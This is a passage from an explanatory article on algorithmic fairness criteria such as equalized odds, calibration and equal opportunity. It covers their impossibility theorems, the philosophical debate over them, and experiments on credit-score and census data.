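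Woodworth and colleagues respond by weakening the criterion. *Equalized correlations* requires only that

Cov(R, A) × Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) × Cov(Y, A)

so the score may be correlated with the group only to the extent that the outcome accounts for it. Among linear models that use all the features, the best one under squared error is then a simple adjustment of the best unconstrained model. Correcting afterwards is optimal again, and the computation is easy. The price is a weaker guarantee. When the data follow a joint normal distribution, equalized correlations and equalized odds are equivalent for linear models, but in general a score can satisfy the weaker condition while error rates still differ.

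### Whether equalized odds needs randomness

Even a classifier trained on all the features usually has to make random draws to satisfy equalized odds. Tang and Zhang show that a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalized odds only if the features are distributed in particular ways within each group.

Their examples show how restrictive this is. Suppose the only feature is X, which is either 0 or 1. In group 0, 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters have X = 1, while in group 1 the figures are 20% and 70%. We can describe a rule's effect on each group by the share of defaulters and the share of repayers it accepts, in that order. A deterministic rule that doesn't accept or refuse everyone in a group can put group 0 at (0.4, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.4), and group 1 at (0.7, 0.2) or (0.3, 0.8). Neither of group 0's points matches either of group 1's, so no useful deterministic rule satisfies equalized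 odds. If the figures for group 0 were 80% and 30% instead, the lender could accept people with X = 1 in group 0 and X = 0 in group 1, and both groups would be at (0.3, 0.8). In general, there is no reason to expect the points to match.

Randomness solves the problem in the unlucky case. The lender accepts everyone with X = 1 in group 0. In group 1, it accepts at random 68% of those with X = 0 and 28% of those with X = 1, which brings both groups to (0.4, 0.6). Tang and Zhang simulated this case ten times with 500 people. A deterministic classifier trained for fairness was 55% accurate, with a gap of 0.34 between the groups' error rates, while a randomized one was 54% accurate, with a gap of 0.03.

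They prove more generally that randomized post-processing can turn any non-trivial yes/no predictor into a non-trivial one that satisfies equalized odds. But the proof works only if the true positive rate differs from the false positive rate in every group. In the 90%/80% example, the model that predicts A fails this condition even though it is correct for 90% of applicants, so its correction is useless.

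The guarantee also assumes that each applicant gets only one draw. Tang and Zhang describe a bank client with a score between the two thresholds who keeps asking the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. In the earlier example with thresholds of 720 and 560, if everyone in group 0 did this, the group would in effect have a single threshold of 560. It would move from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.9) while group 1 stayed at (0.3, 0.7), and equalized odds would fail.

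### When to correct afterwards

A lender that trains its own model can impose fairness during training, or at least keep a well-calibrated score to correct afterwards. One that buys its predictions has fewer options, but it should ask for scores instead of yes/no answers.

Neither approach can add information that the features lack. Hardt and colleagues warn that a corrected predictor can be close to the best fair one and still perform poorly in absolute terms, and that it can be much less accurate than the original. They therefore advise correcting afterwards only when better features and more data are unavailable.

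Better features can lower the error rate in the 90%/80% example. With only A and X, no rule that satisfies equalized odds has an error rate below 20%. Suppose the lender finds two more features that are each right 80% of the time in both groups, and that X and the two new features make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of the three has an error rate of 10.4%, close to the original model's 10%, and satisfies equalized odds without any correction.

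## Proofs and arguments about fairness: what equal error rates can show

The theorems so far concern how much accuracy a lender gives up to satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues prove that no oblivious criterion, meaning one that uses only data on outcomes, groups and scores, can determine whether a lender that satisfies equalized odds treats people fairly. They describe two lending scenarios in which these data are identical, but the same score seems objectionable in one and acceptable in the other.

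### Two scenarios with the same data

In the ancestry scenario, the lender has two features. X1 reveals the applicant's group and contains no other information about repayment. Hardt and colleagues give the languages spoken at home and a great-great-grandfather's profession as examples. X2 measures financial activity. Among applicants who repay, X2 has the same distribution in both groups, and the same is true among those who default, so a score that uses X2 alone satisfies equalized odds. But one group repays more often, so a lender that also uses X1 predicts better. The most accurate score moves each applicant up or down according to ancestry, which Hardt and colleagues say seems in a sense to be "profiling".

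In the wealth scenario, the lender has one feature, X3, such as wealth or annual income. The chance of repaying depends on wealth alone, and one group is wealthier on average. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which does not seem directly discriminatory. It still violates equalized odds, because repayers in the wealthier group tend to have higher scores than those in the other group. To satisfy the criterion, the lender must lower the wealthier group's scores relative to the other group's, a form of what Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

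In the proof, the two groups are the same size, and A and Y take the values 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which shortens the formulas. R* is the most accurate score, and R̃ is the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. N(μ, 1) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1.

- Ancestry scenario: X1 = A. The chance of outcome y in group a is 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)). X2 is Y plus noise from N(0, 1). The scores are R* = A + X2 and R̃ = X2.
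- Wealth scenario: in group a, X3 comes from N(a + 1, 1) with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)) and otherwise from N(a − 1, 1). The chance of outcome y at wealth x is 1 / (1 + exp(−2yx)). The scores are R* = X3 and R̃ = X3 − A.

The first step is to show that R* has the same distribution in both scenarios. In the ancestry scenario, a member of group a repays with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)). If the member repays, R* is a + 1 plus noise. If not, R* is a − 1 plus noise. The same mixture defines wealth in the other scenario.

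Next, take the members of group a who have R* = r in the ancestry scenario. By Bayes' rule, their chance of outcome y is proportional to

exp(ay) × exp((r − a)y) = exp(ry)

The factor exp(ay) comes from the group's base rate and exp((r − a)y) from the noise. Their product is exp(ry), which doesn't depend on the group, so the chance of repaying is 1 / (1 + exp(−2r)) in both groups, as in the wealth scenario. The joint distribution of A, Y and R* is therefore the same in both scenarios. It remains the same when R̃ is included, because R̃ equals R* − A in both scenarios.

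The scenarios are very different for a borrower. Suppose the lender uses R* and accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, which means a score of 0 or more. In the ancestry scenario, two applicants from different groups with the same financial record, X2 = 0.5, have scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The lender accepts one and refuses the other because of their ancestry. In the wealth scenario, the applicants with scores of 1.5 and −0.5 differ in wealth, and any two equally wealthy applicants get the same decision.

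The positions reverse with R̃. In the ancestry scenario, the two applicants with the same record both get a loan. In the wealth scenario, two applicants with wealth of 0.5 both have a 73% chance of repaying, but their corrected scores are −0.5 in group 1 and 1.5 in group −1, so the lender refuses the applicant from group 1.

A regulator with records of outcomes, groups and scores would calculate the same rates in either scenario:

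| Rule | Group 1: true / false positive rate | Group −1: true / false positive rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if R* is above 0 | 98% / 50% | 50% / 2% | 8% |
| Accept if R̃ is above 0 | 84% / 16% | 84% / 16% | 16% |

If the regulator condemns R* on the basis of these records, it must do so in both scenarios. Demographic parity, calibration and any other oblivious test also give the same result in both. Seeing the features does not help much, because a dataset with all three features, in which X3 = X1 + X2, fits both scenarios. To tell them apart, the regulator has to know what the features mean or make assumptions about what causes repayment.

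Similarly, *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) compares two hypothetical situations in which police search drivers at the same rates and find contraband at the same rates. The usual tests suggest discrimination against red drivers in both situations. In one of them, however, the police search blue drivers who have at least a 25% chance of carrying contraband, but search red drivers only if the chance is at least 30%, so the discrimination is against blue drivers. The paper proposes estimating these thresholds directly.

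### What passing or failing means

Hardt and colleagues conclude that satisfying equalized odds, or any other oblivious measure, is not conclusive proof of fairness, and that violating it is not proof of unfairness. They offer the criterion as a way to discover and measure possible problems, which they believe nobody can resolve without substantial investigation of the particular domain. A lender with unequal true positive rates across groups therefore has to find out why. It can drop a feature like ancestry if that is the cause, but if the cause is wealth, it has to decide whether to compensate for a difference it did not create.

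Wattenberg and colleagues end their companion page in the same way. They call equal opportunity "just one of many tools" and say that mathematics alone is unlikely to lead to the best solutions. Hardt's later textbook with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan covers measurement and judgement in separate chapters. Its chapter *Relative notions of fairness* says that statistical criteria help to highlight differences between groups, then separately discusses the moral reasons for objecting to those differences.

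This modest position fits a diagnostic better than an algorithm. The post-processing method removes the gap without an investigation, whatever the cause. In the wealth scenario, it does so by treating equally wealthy applicants differently. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a kind of affirmative action.

### The conflict with calibration and predictive value

In the proof, a given value of R* means the same chance of repaying in both groups, so R* has *calibration within groups*. The corrected score R̃ lacks this property, because a score of 0 means an 88% chance of repaying in group 1 and a 12% chance in group −1. Other researchers showed at about the same time that this conflict between calibration and equal error rates is general.

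Equal error rates became a public dispute in 2016 through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested. Long (2020) recounts in *Fairness in machine learning* that the news organization ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not rearrested, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a high-risk label. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Papers on COMPAS usually call the mislabelled defendants false positives because the score predicts the bad outcome, but they correspond to refused repayers in the lending terms used here. In those terms, the true positive rate is the share of defendants not rearrested who had no high-risk label. It was about 55% for black defendants and 77% for white defendants, so the label violated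 equal opportunity.

Both sides could be right because their measures divide by different totals. The *positive predictive value*, V, is the share of accepted applicants who repay. For a group with base rate b, true positive rate T and false positive rate F, Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, give the formula

V = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

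which rearranges to

F = b / (1 − b) × (1 − V) / V × T

Suppose the lender wants 80% of its loans to be repaid (V = 0.8) and 60% of repayers to be accepted (T = 0.6) in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, it accepts 300 of the 500 repayers and 75 of the 500 defaulters, a false positive rate of 15%. In the second, it accepts 120 of the 200 repayers and 30 of the 800 defaulters, a false positive rate of 3.75%. If the lender instead raised the second group's false positive rate to 15%, it would accept 120 defaulters along with the 120 repayers, and only half of that group's loans would be repaid.

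When base rates differ, two groups can have the same V, T and F only in marginal cases, such as when the lender accepts no defaulters at all. Alexandra Chouldechova proved the incompatibility for yes/no predictions. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version for scores, which also has a short derivation. Let p be the average score of a group's repayers and n the average score of its defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

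b × p + (1 − b) × n = b

If two groups with different base rates had the same p and the same n, this equation would have to hold for two values of b. That is possible only if p = 1 and n = 0, so the score would have to predict everyone perfectly.

Geoff Pleiss and colleagues call n the generalized false positive rate and 1 − p the generalized false negative rate. The equation implies that a lender with calibrated scores may be able to equalize one of these rates across groups, but not both. If repayers have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, defaulters must average 0.3 in the group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.075 in the group with a base rate of 0.2.

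Fairness would have to require all of the criteria for these theorems to show that every imperfect predictor is unfair in some way, which is how many people read them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu, who say that treating an incompatibility of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems do not settle which of the criteria matter.

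### Approximate compliance

The theorems rule out exact equality, so Jiang and Dobriban look for decisions that satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values, each within a chosen tolerance. Like Cruz and Hardt, they first choose a point for each group within the area that its ROC curve allows, and then adjust the model's decisions to reach it. Predictive value is a ratio, so including it makes the conditions nonlinear and the problem harder. They make the conditions linear again by fixing a target predictive value and requiring every group to be within half the tolerance of it. They solve a linear program for each of many targets and keep the best solution. On COMPAS records and US census income data, they satisfied all three criteria approximately, with few changed decisions and a nearly optimal loss of accuracy.

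By the formula for F, this should be easy when the base rates are close. With V = 0.8 and T = 0.6 as before, base rates of 50% and 45% require false positive rates of 15% and 12.3%, so a tolerance of three percentage points is enough. Better predictions also help. If V is 0.95, even base rates of 50% and 20% require false positive rates of only 3.2% and 0.8%. A lender can also nearly close the gap by lending to very few people, but this turns away most of those who would repay. If it accepts only 6% of repayers and V is 0.8, the false positive rates for the same base rates are 1.5% and about 0.4%. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only when the rates themselves are also given.

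### Changing what a decision is worth

The theorems also assume that base rates are fixed. Penn and Patty (2026) drop that assumption in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. In their model, people decide how to behave partly according to how an institution will classify them, and the institution controls the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit. The institution first uses randomized post-processing to equalize the groups' error rates, then adjusts the stakes for each group until the same share of each chooses to comply. The groups then have equal base rates as well as equal error rates, so their predictive values are also equal.

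Suppose a tax office pays a reward to people it classifies as compliant. After post-processing, 70% of compliant people and 20% of others in both groups get the reward, so complying raises a person's chance of getting it by 50 percentage points. A $100 reward therefore makes complying worth $50 on average. If the cost of complying is spread evenly between $0 and $100 in the first group and between $0 and $200 in the second, 50% of the first group and 25% of the second will comply. Raising the second group's reward to $200 brings its compliance up to 50% and removes the conflict.

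The drawback is that the same classification now pays $100 to one person and $200 to another. Penn and Patty do not recommend this or any other remedy, but they point out that institutions already do something similar with means-tested benefits and income-based fines. They propose two further criteria, equal stakes and aligned incentives. An institution can satisfy these together with equal error rates and equal predictive values in a broad set of circumstances, but not always.

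The escape from the impossibility theorems depends on people being able to choose the outcome. A taxpayer can decide to file honestly, but someone with undiagnosed diabetes cannot respond to a reward for being healthy, and a borrower who loses a job may default whatever the loan terms. Where behaviour does respond, the model shows that the institution's policy can partly determine the base rates in those theorems.

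### The case for one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equal error rates are the wrong goal even when a lender can achieve them. They propose that the lender estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then treat equally risky people alike. If every default costs c and every refusal of someone who would repay costs m, the best policy is to lend to each applicant whose chance of repaying is at least c / (c + m).

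This rule usually produces unequal error rates. Suppose both errors cost the same, so the threshold is 0.5. In group 0, half the applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying and half have a 0.3 chance. In group 1, half have a 0.7 chance and half have a 0.4 chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender accepts 450 of the 600 repayers in group 0 and 350 of the 550 in group 1. The true positive rates are 75% and 64%, even though the estimates are perfectly calibrated and the lender applies the same threshold to everyone.

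The lender could equalize the rates by lowering group 0's rate, but it would have to refuse about 15% of the group 0 applicants who have a 0.9 chance of repaying, while accepting everyone in group 1 with a 0.7 chance. It could instead raise group 1's rate, but it would have to accept about 31% of the group 1 applicants with a 0.4 chance, who are more likely to default than to repay.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a lender applies the same standard to everyone depends on its decisions at the margin, near the threshold. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they reflect the shape of each group's risk distribution as well as the lender's standard. Groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, whatever features the lender uses.

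They estimate the effect on the Broward County data, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Suppose the best policy is to detain everyone with at least a 25% risk, which amounts to detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. To equalize the share of harmless defendants in jail, courts would need to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for black defendants. They would then jail some low-risk white defendants and release some high-risk black defendants. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, black communities would bear much of the harm from these releases.

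*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) makes the same case about diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with a risk above 1.5%, they miss 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. To miss 0.7% of both, they would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients. An Asian patient with a 2.4% risk would then go without a test that a white patient with a 1% risk receives. The objection is especially strong here because the correction withholds a useful test from people who need it, and the gap it closes is less than two percentage points. In the later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show more generally that such fairness constraints typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that some other policy does better on every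 goal at stake.

The argument depends on its assumptions about costs. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that separate thresholds may be right if an error harms one group more than another, or if lending to a poorer group would improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias, including those that treat it as a departure from profit maximization, encode the decision maker's interests. Kasy would study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups. A bank's threshold of c / (c + m) is best for its applicants only if c and m include the applicants' own losses from a default and a refusal.

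The argument also depends on the information behind the risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that bases its estimates on ZIP codes alone. Its scores are calibrated if black and white residents of each ZIP code default equally often. The bank can then apply one threshold to everyone and still refuse nearly all black applicants, including those whose income and credit history would qualify them. Comparing true positive rates would reveal this problem, which a calibration check would miss. The comparison can't prove that the bank is discriminating, but it would give a regulator a reason to ask why the bank ignores income.

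### Whether unequal error rates wrong anyone

Philosophers have asked whether a gap in error rates is ever unfair in itself. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines that each person gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the labelled chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

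The algorithm correctly predicts heads for 9 of those 10 people in room A but only 6 in room B. Among the people who get tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 3 of 10 in room A and 4 of 10 in room B. It violates all of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers except calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. Yet the algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, so nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness, but accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness.

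In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply by Eleonora Viganò and colleagues, who hold that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Each coin has its own chance printed on it, whereas a lender has to infer an applicant's chance from other people's records and chooses which records to use. Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences the features people have. The coin example still refutes the claim that equal error rates are necessary for fairness in every possible case, but it doesn't show how often a gap in error rates between real groups is as innocent as the one between the rooms.

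Long describes a teacher who grades two sections of a course with the same procedure. In both sections, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve one. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A, and 2 of them get a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A, and 4 of them get a B. Filbert, who wrote one of those 4, complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get a B in his section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, since the teacher would have graded him the same way there. Long argues that if nobody in a group has a reason to prefer the other group's position, nobody in it has a complaint about fairness.

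Long's conclusion depends on the words "in the same way", as the two scenarios of Hardt and colleagues show. If the deserving papers in section 2 look weaker on average, just as repayers in the poorer group have less wealth in one scenario, Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section and Long is right. But if the teacher knows that section 2 is weaker and marks its borderline papers down, as the lender does in the ancestry scenario, the same paper could have earned an A in section 1. Filbert would then have a good reason to wish he had been there. Long's example stipulates that the procedure is the same, but a student who sees only the error rates cannot know that. Long's argument shows that a gap in error rates is not sufficient for unfairness, which Hardt and colleagues already accept.

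Long also explains why equal error rates seem to express equal opportunity. If a lender knew which 150 applicants would repay but had money for only 120, a fair lottery would give each the same chance of a loan, and the groups' true positive rates would be equal on average. But a real lender doesn't know who will repay, so it has to weigh the two kinds of error for each applicant, and it can equalize the rates only by weighing them differently in different groups. Long adds that the criterion can hurt the group it is supposed to help. If a city used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equalizing the same error rates would require black defendants to meet a higher risk threshold to get the money.

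Others defend comparing error rates, usually as something weaker than a definition of fairness. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive value concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to act. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which partly reflects how a decision maker weighs the two errors. If a court jails many harmless people to catch one dangerous person in one group, but few in another, it may care less about the first group. Base rates also affect the ratio, so Hellman treats a difference between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than as unfairness itself.

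Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a stronger principle, under which people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects. If actually repaying is what justifies a loan, the principle amounts to equal opportunity. If the justification is the chance of repaying given what the lender could know, the principle supports a single threshold. Much of the dispute depends on which justification one accepts. An applicant who would have repaid can reasonably appeal to actual repayment, but the lender has to decide before it knows who will repay, so it can act only on the chance.

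The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several views that connect the choice to social conditions. David Grant argues that poor people who would repay have trouble proving it, because they have fewer of the features that predict repayment. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their test depends on what the makers could have done, which error rates alone do not show.

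Fabian Beigang suggests matching people from different groups who are alike in other respects and comparing error rates within the matched sample. This would separate the two scenarios in the proof. Under R*, applicants with the same financial record get different scores in the ancestry scenario, while applicants with the same wealth get the same score in the wealth scenario. But someone has to decide which features to match on, so the test is no longer oblivious. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that race or sex can be separated from such features. If being poorer is partly what it means to belong to a racial group in a given society, matching on wealth removes some of the disadvantage the test was meant to detect.

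### Testing the incentive argument

Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates on the ground that they give the lender a reason to invest in better prediction. This defence does not assume that a gap in error rates wrongs anyone. One of Corbett-Davies and Goel's two replies is that unequal error rates need not mean worse prediction. They measure the quality of risk estimates in Broward County by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. This chance is 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet black non-reoffenders are much more likely than white non-reoffenders to be above the threshold. Better data on black defendants would not necessarily close that gap.

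They also reply that worse prediction can close the gap in error rates. They replaced the risk estimates of low-risk and high-risk black defendants with the average of the two, for larger and larger groups, and kept the threshold at 25%. The estimates moved towards the average for all black defendants, which is below the threshold, so fewer people were above it. The error rates became equal when the quality measure had fallen to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. By then, the black defendants still in jail were no longer the riskiest.

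This is a serious problem for a rule that requires only that the rates be equal, but less of one for a decision maker that bears the losses from its own errors. The averaged estimates can be computed from the original estimates and the group, so someone who keeps the originals can still make any decision based on the averages. Averaging therefore can't reduce the lowest loss that post-processing can reach, and usually increases it. The danger is greatest where other people bear the losses, as when a company sells scores and needs only to pass a test.

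The lending example with risks of 0.9 and 0.3 in group 0 and 0.7 and 0.4 in group 1 can show how strong the incentive is. Suppose the lender can buy data that divide group 1 into halves with chances of 0.825 and 0.275. This raises group 1's true positive rate from 64% to 75%, the same as group 0's. If both errors cost the same and the lender always chooses the cheapest correction, the total errors among the 2,000 applicants are:

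| Requirement | Errors with present data | Errors with better data | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 425 | 125 |
| Equal opportunity | 581 | 425 | 156 |
| Equalized odds | 702 | 453 | 249 |

Equal opportunity makes the better data 25% more valuable to the lender, and equalized odds doubles their value. The difference is larger for small groups. If group 1 has 100 members, the data save about 13 errors with no fairness requirement, 16 under equal opportunity and 136 under equalized odds. If the data cost the lender as much as 50 errors would, it would buy them only under equalized odds. This supports Hardt and colleagues' claim that equalized odds gives a much stronger incentive, because the errors it adds do not shrink in proportion to the group's size.

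Requiring equal rates gives a lender an incentive to improve predictions about whichever group is behind, but the incentive weakens once the rates are equal. With 1,000 people in each group again, suppose better data would divide group 1 into halves with chances of 0.9 and 0.2. Without any requirement, this would prevent another 75 errors. Under equal opportunity it would prevent only 42, because group 1's true positive rate would now be higher than group 0's and the lender would have to correct the new gap. Under equalized odds it would prevent 59.

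As in the earlier worked example, applicants share the burden until the lender improves its predictions. Here, equalized odds leaves 68 more repayers in group 0 without a loan.

A decision maker can also change its error rates by changing who is in the records. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to charge many black people with minor drug offences. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so the courts release them before trial. The share of harmless black defendants who are jailed falls because the total number of harmless black defendants has grown, although nobody has left jail and more black people face charges. A lender could do the same by advertising to very safe borrowers in group 1. Its true positive rate for the group would rise, even though it would still refuse the applicants it refused before.

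## Experiments on datasets

The theorems establish when a correction loses as little accuracy as possible, but the size of the loss depends on the data. Hardt and colleagues calculated it for a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, produced by the credit bureau TransUnion. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The protected attribute is race, with four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and black.

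### What each criterion costs a lender

The imagined lender makes money on anyone with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting, so one default cancels the profit from 82/18, or about 4.6, good loans. Hardt and colleagues found the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

| Rule | What the thresholds must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group's threshold is where 82% do not default | 100% |
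| One threshold | Be the same score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept the same share of repayers in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Accept the same share of repayers and the same share of defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Accept the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Equalized odds costs 19.8%. The score predicts default best for white borrowers, who are the majority, and equal opportunity lets the lender use those better predictions to turn away more white defaulters. Under equalized odds, the lender can be no more accurate for any group than it is for the group with the lowest ROC curve, so the largest group loses the most accuracy. Because defaults are so expensive, the lender also becomes more cautious, and repayers in all four groups find it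 slightly harder to get a loan.

A single threshold costs the lender almost no profit, but among applicants who would repay, it leaves black applicants much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Under demographic parity, black applicants who would repay are the most likely to qualify.

The percentages illustrate the method and do not estimate a real bank's losses. Hardt and colleagues worked from summary curves, which give the distribution of scores in each group and the share of non-defaulters at each score. They did not test the thresholds on new borrowers. They also counted a default on any account, whereas a lender cares about default on the new loan. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on a given new loan. They chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equal opportunity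 and equalized odds more clearly.

### Whether extra loans help the borrowers

A default costs the borrower something as well, since it lowers their credit score and makes the next loan harder to get. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness criteria leave the disadvantaged group better off one period later. Hardt is one of the co-authors. In their model, a borrower whose chance of repaying is ρ can expect a change in score of

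gain from repaying × ρ − loss from defaulting × (1 − ρ)

Applicants who get no loan keep their old score. A policy causes *active harm* if the group's average score falls, and *relative harm* if that average ends up lower than it would under profit maximization.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. In an invented group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. A lender that breaks even at an 82% chance of repaying accepts only the first 20, which raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the first 50 would raise it by 16.1 points. If demographic parity raised the lending rate to 80%, to match a richer group, four times as many people would get loans as under the lender's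 own rule, but the group's average score would fall by 1.9 points.

Liu and colleagues assume that lenders set a stricter standard for a loan than borrowers should set for themselves, since a bank loses the whole amount in a default and earns only interest otherwise. Under this assumption, maximizing profit never lowers the disadvantaged group's average score, but demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise it, leave it unchanged or lower it. The danger of lending too much is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because raising its lending rate then costs the lender less than cutting lending to everyone else. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group by equalizing the true positive rates. This happens when a profit-maximizing lender would accept a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of those who would repay.

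They then ran the model on the 2003 credit scores. Demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score in one of the settings they compared, while equal opportunity did not lower it in any of them. This does not show that equal opportunity is better in general, because they also found populations in which demographic parity helps and equal opportunity harms. Both criteria do better when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, since some of the people it wrongly considers too risky would benefit from a loan.

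The answer can change again over a longer period. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) follows a model of similar credit data through many rounds of lending. In this model, demographic parity hurts the advantaged group at first, but both groups eventually settle in a better position than the advantaged group started in.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when the lender would gain too. They simulated 500,000 black and white applicants from the 2003 data. The lender lost 5 on each default and earned 1 on each repaid loan. Repaying added 75 points, defaulting subtracted 150 and being rejected subtracted 50. They measured unfairness as the rejection rate of the group rejected more often, so the lender could reduce it only by accepting more people from that group.

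The most profitable threshold for black applicants was initially about 655. Once scores had changed, for every policy with a threshold between about 580 and 655, some fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and the applicants and better for one of them. Applicants just below the break-even point cost the lender little today. Those who repay come back as profitable customers, and the lender can turn away those who default. The threshold for white applicants did not change.

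The result was different when the lender had to shrink the gap between the two rejection rates. It did this partly by raising the threshold for white applicants from about 600 to as much as 700, and so gave up profitable loans to the larger group. In this setting, its later losses were lowest if it ignored fairness altogether. This adds a practical argument to the levelling-down objection, because in this simulation the lender recovered the cost of raising the worse-off group but not that of lowering the better-off group.

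Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender's accuracy can improve because its borrowers are doing worse. They assumed that defaulting lowers a score by 150 points and that repaying or being rejected leaves it unchanged. When the lender accepted more black applicants who were likely to default, many did, their scores fell, and the lender correctly rejected more of them in the next round. Its accuracy rose while black applicants' average chance of repaying fell, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would count this as progress.

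All of these simulations start from real scores, but the researchers chose how many points a loan adds or takes away, and the conclusions about harm depend on those numbers. If a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of 150, the loans in the invented example would help anyone with at least an even chance of repaying, and lending to 80% of the group would raise its average score by about 19 points.

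### Comparing post-processing with other methods

Other researchers responded to the 2016 paper with hundreds of methods meant to improve on post-processing. Some change the training data and others change the training itself. Cruz and Hardt tested whether these methods do better than post-processing, and found two common errors in the earlier comparisons.

Suppose a new training method gives a model that is 80% accurate, with a gap of 0.05 between the groups' error rates. Post-processing a standard model until the gap is zero gives 78%. These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the new method was allowed a gap of 0.05, while post-processing had to remove the gap entirely. The new method may also have started from a better model, in which case its higher accuracy is unrelated to how it handles fairness.

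Cruz and Hardt remove the first error with a relaxed version of post-processing that can stop at the same gap of 0.05. For the second, they introduce *unprocessing*. They take the scores of the model trained to be fair, drop the fairness requirement, and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy. That accuracy measures how good the underlying scores are. If the new model reaches 83% after unprocessing and the standard model only 81%, the new method produces better scores. The proper test is then to post-process those scores to a gap of 0.05 and check whether accuracy reaches 80%.

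Cruz and Hardt ran this test on six datasets. Five come from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and concern income, commuting time, health insurance, changes of address and employment. Each has between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. The sixth is a survey of 49,075 people's use of medical services. They left out two popular benchmarks, the COMPAS data because of measurement bias and other problems in how the data were gathered, and a German credit dataset because it has only 1,000 records, all from the 1970s.

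Cruz and Hardt used four standard types of model, alone or combined with five fairness methods, for a total of 20 pairings. They trained each pairing 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which makes 1,000 models per run. They ran the five census tasks once with four racial groups and once with two, and the medical survey once, for a total of 11,000 models.

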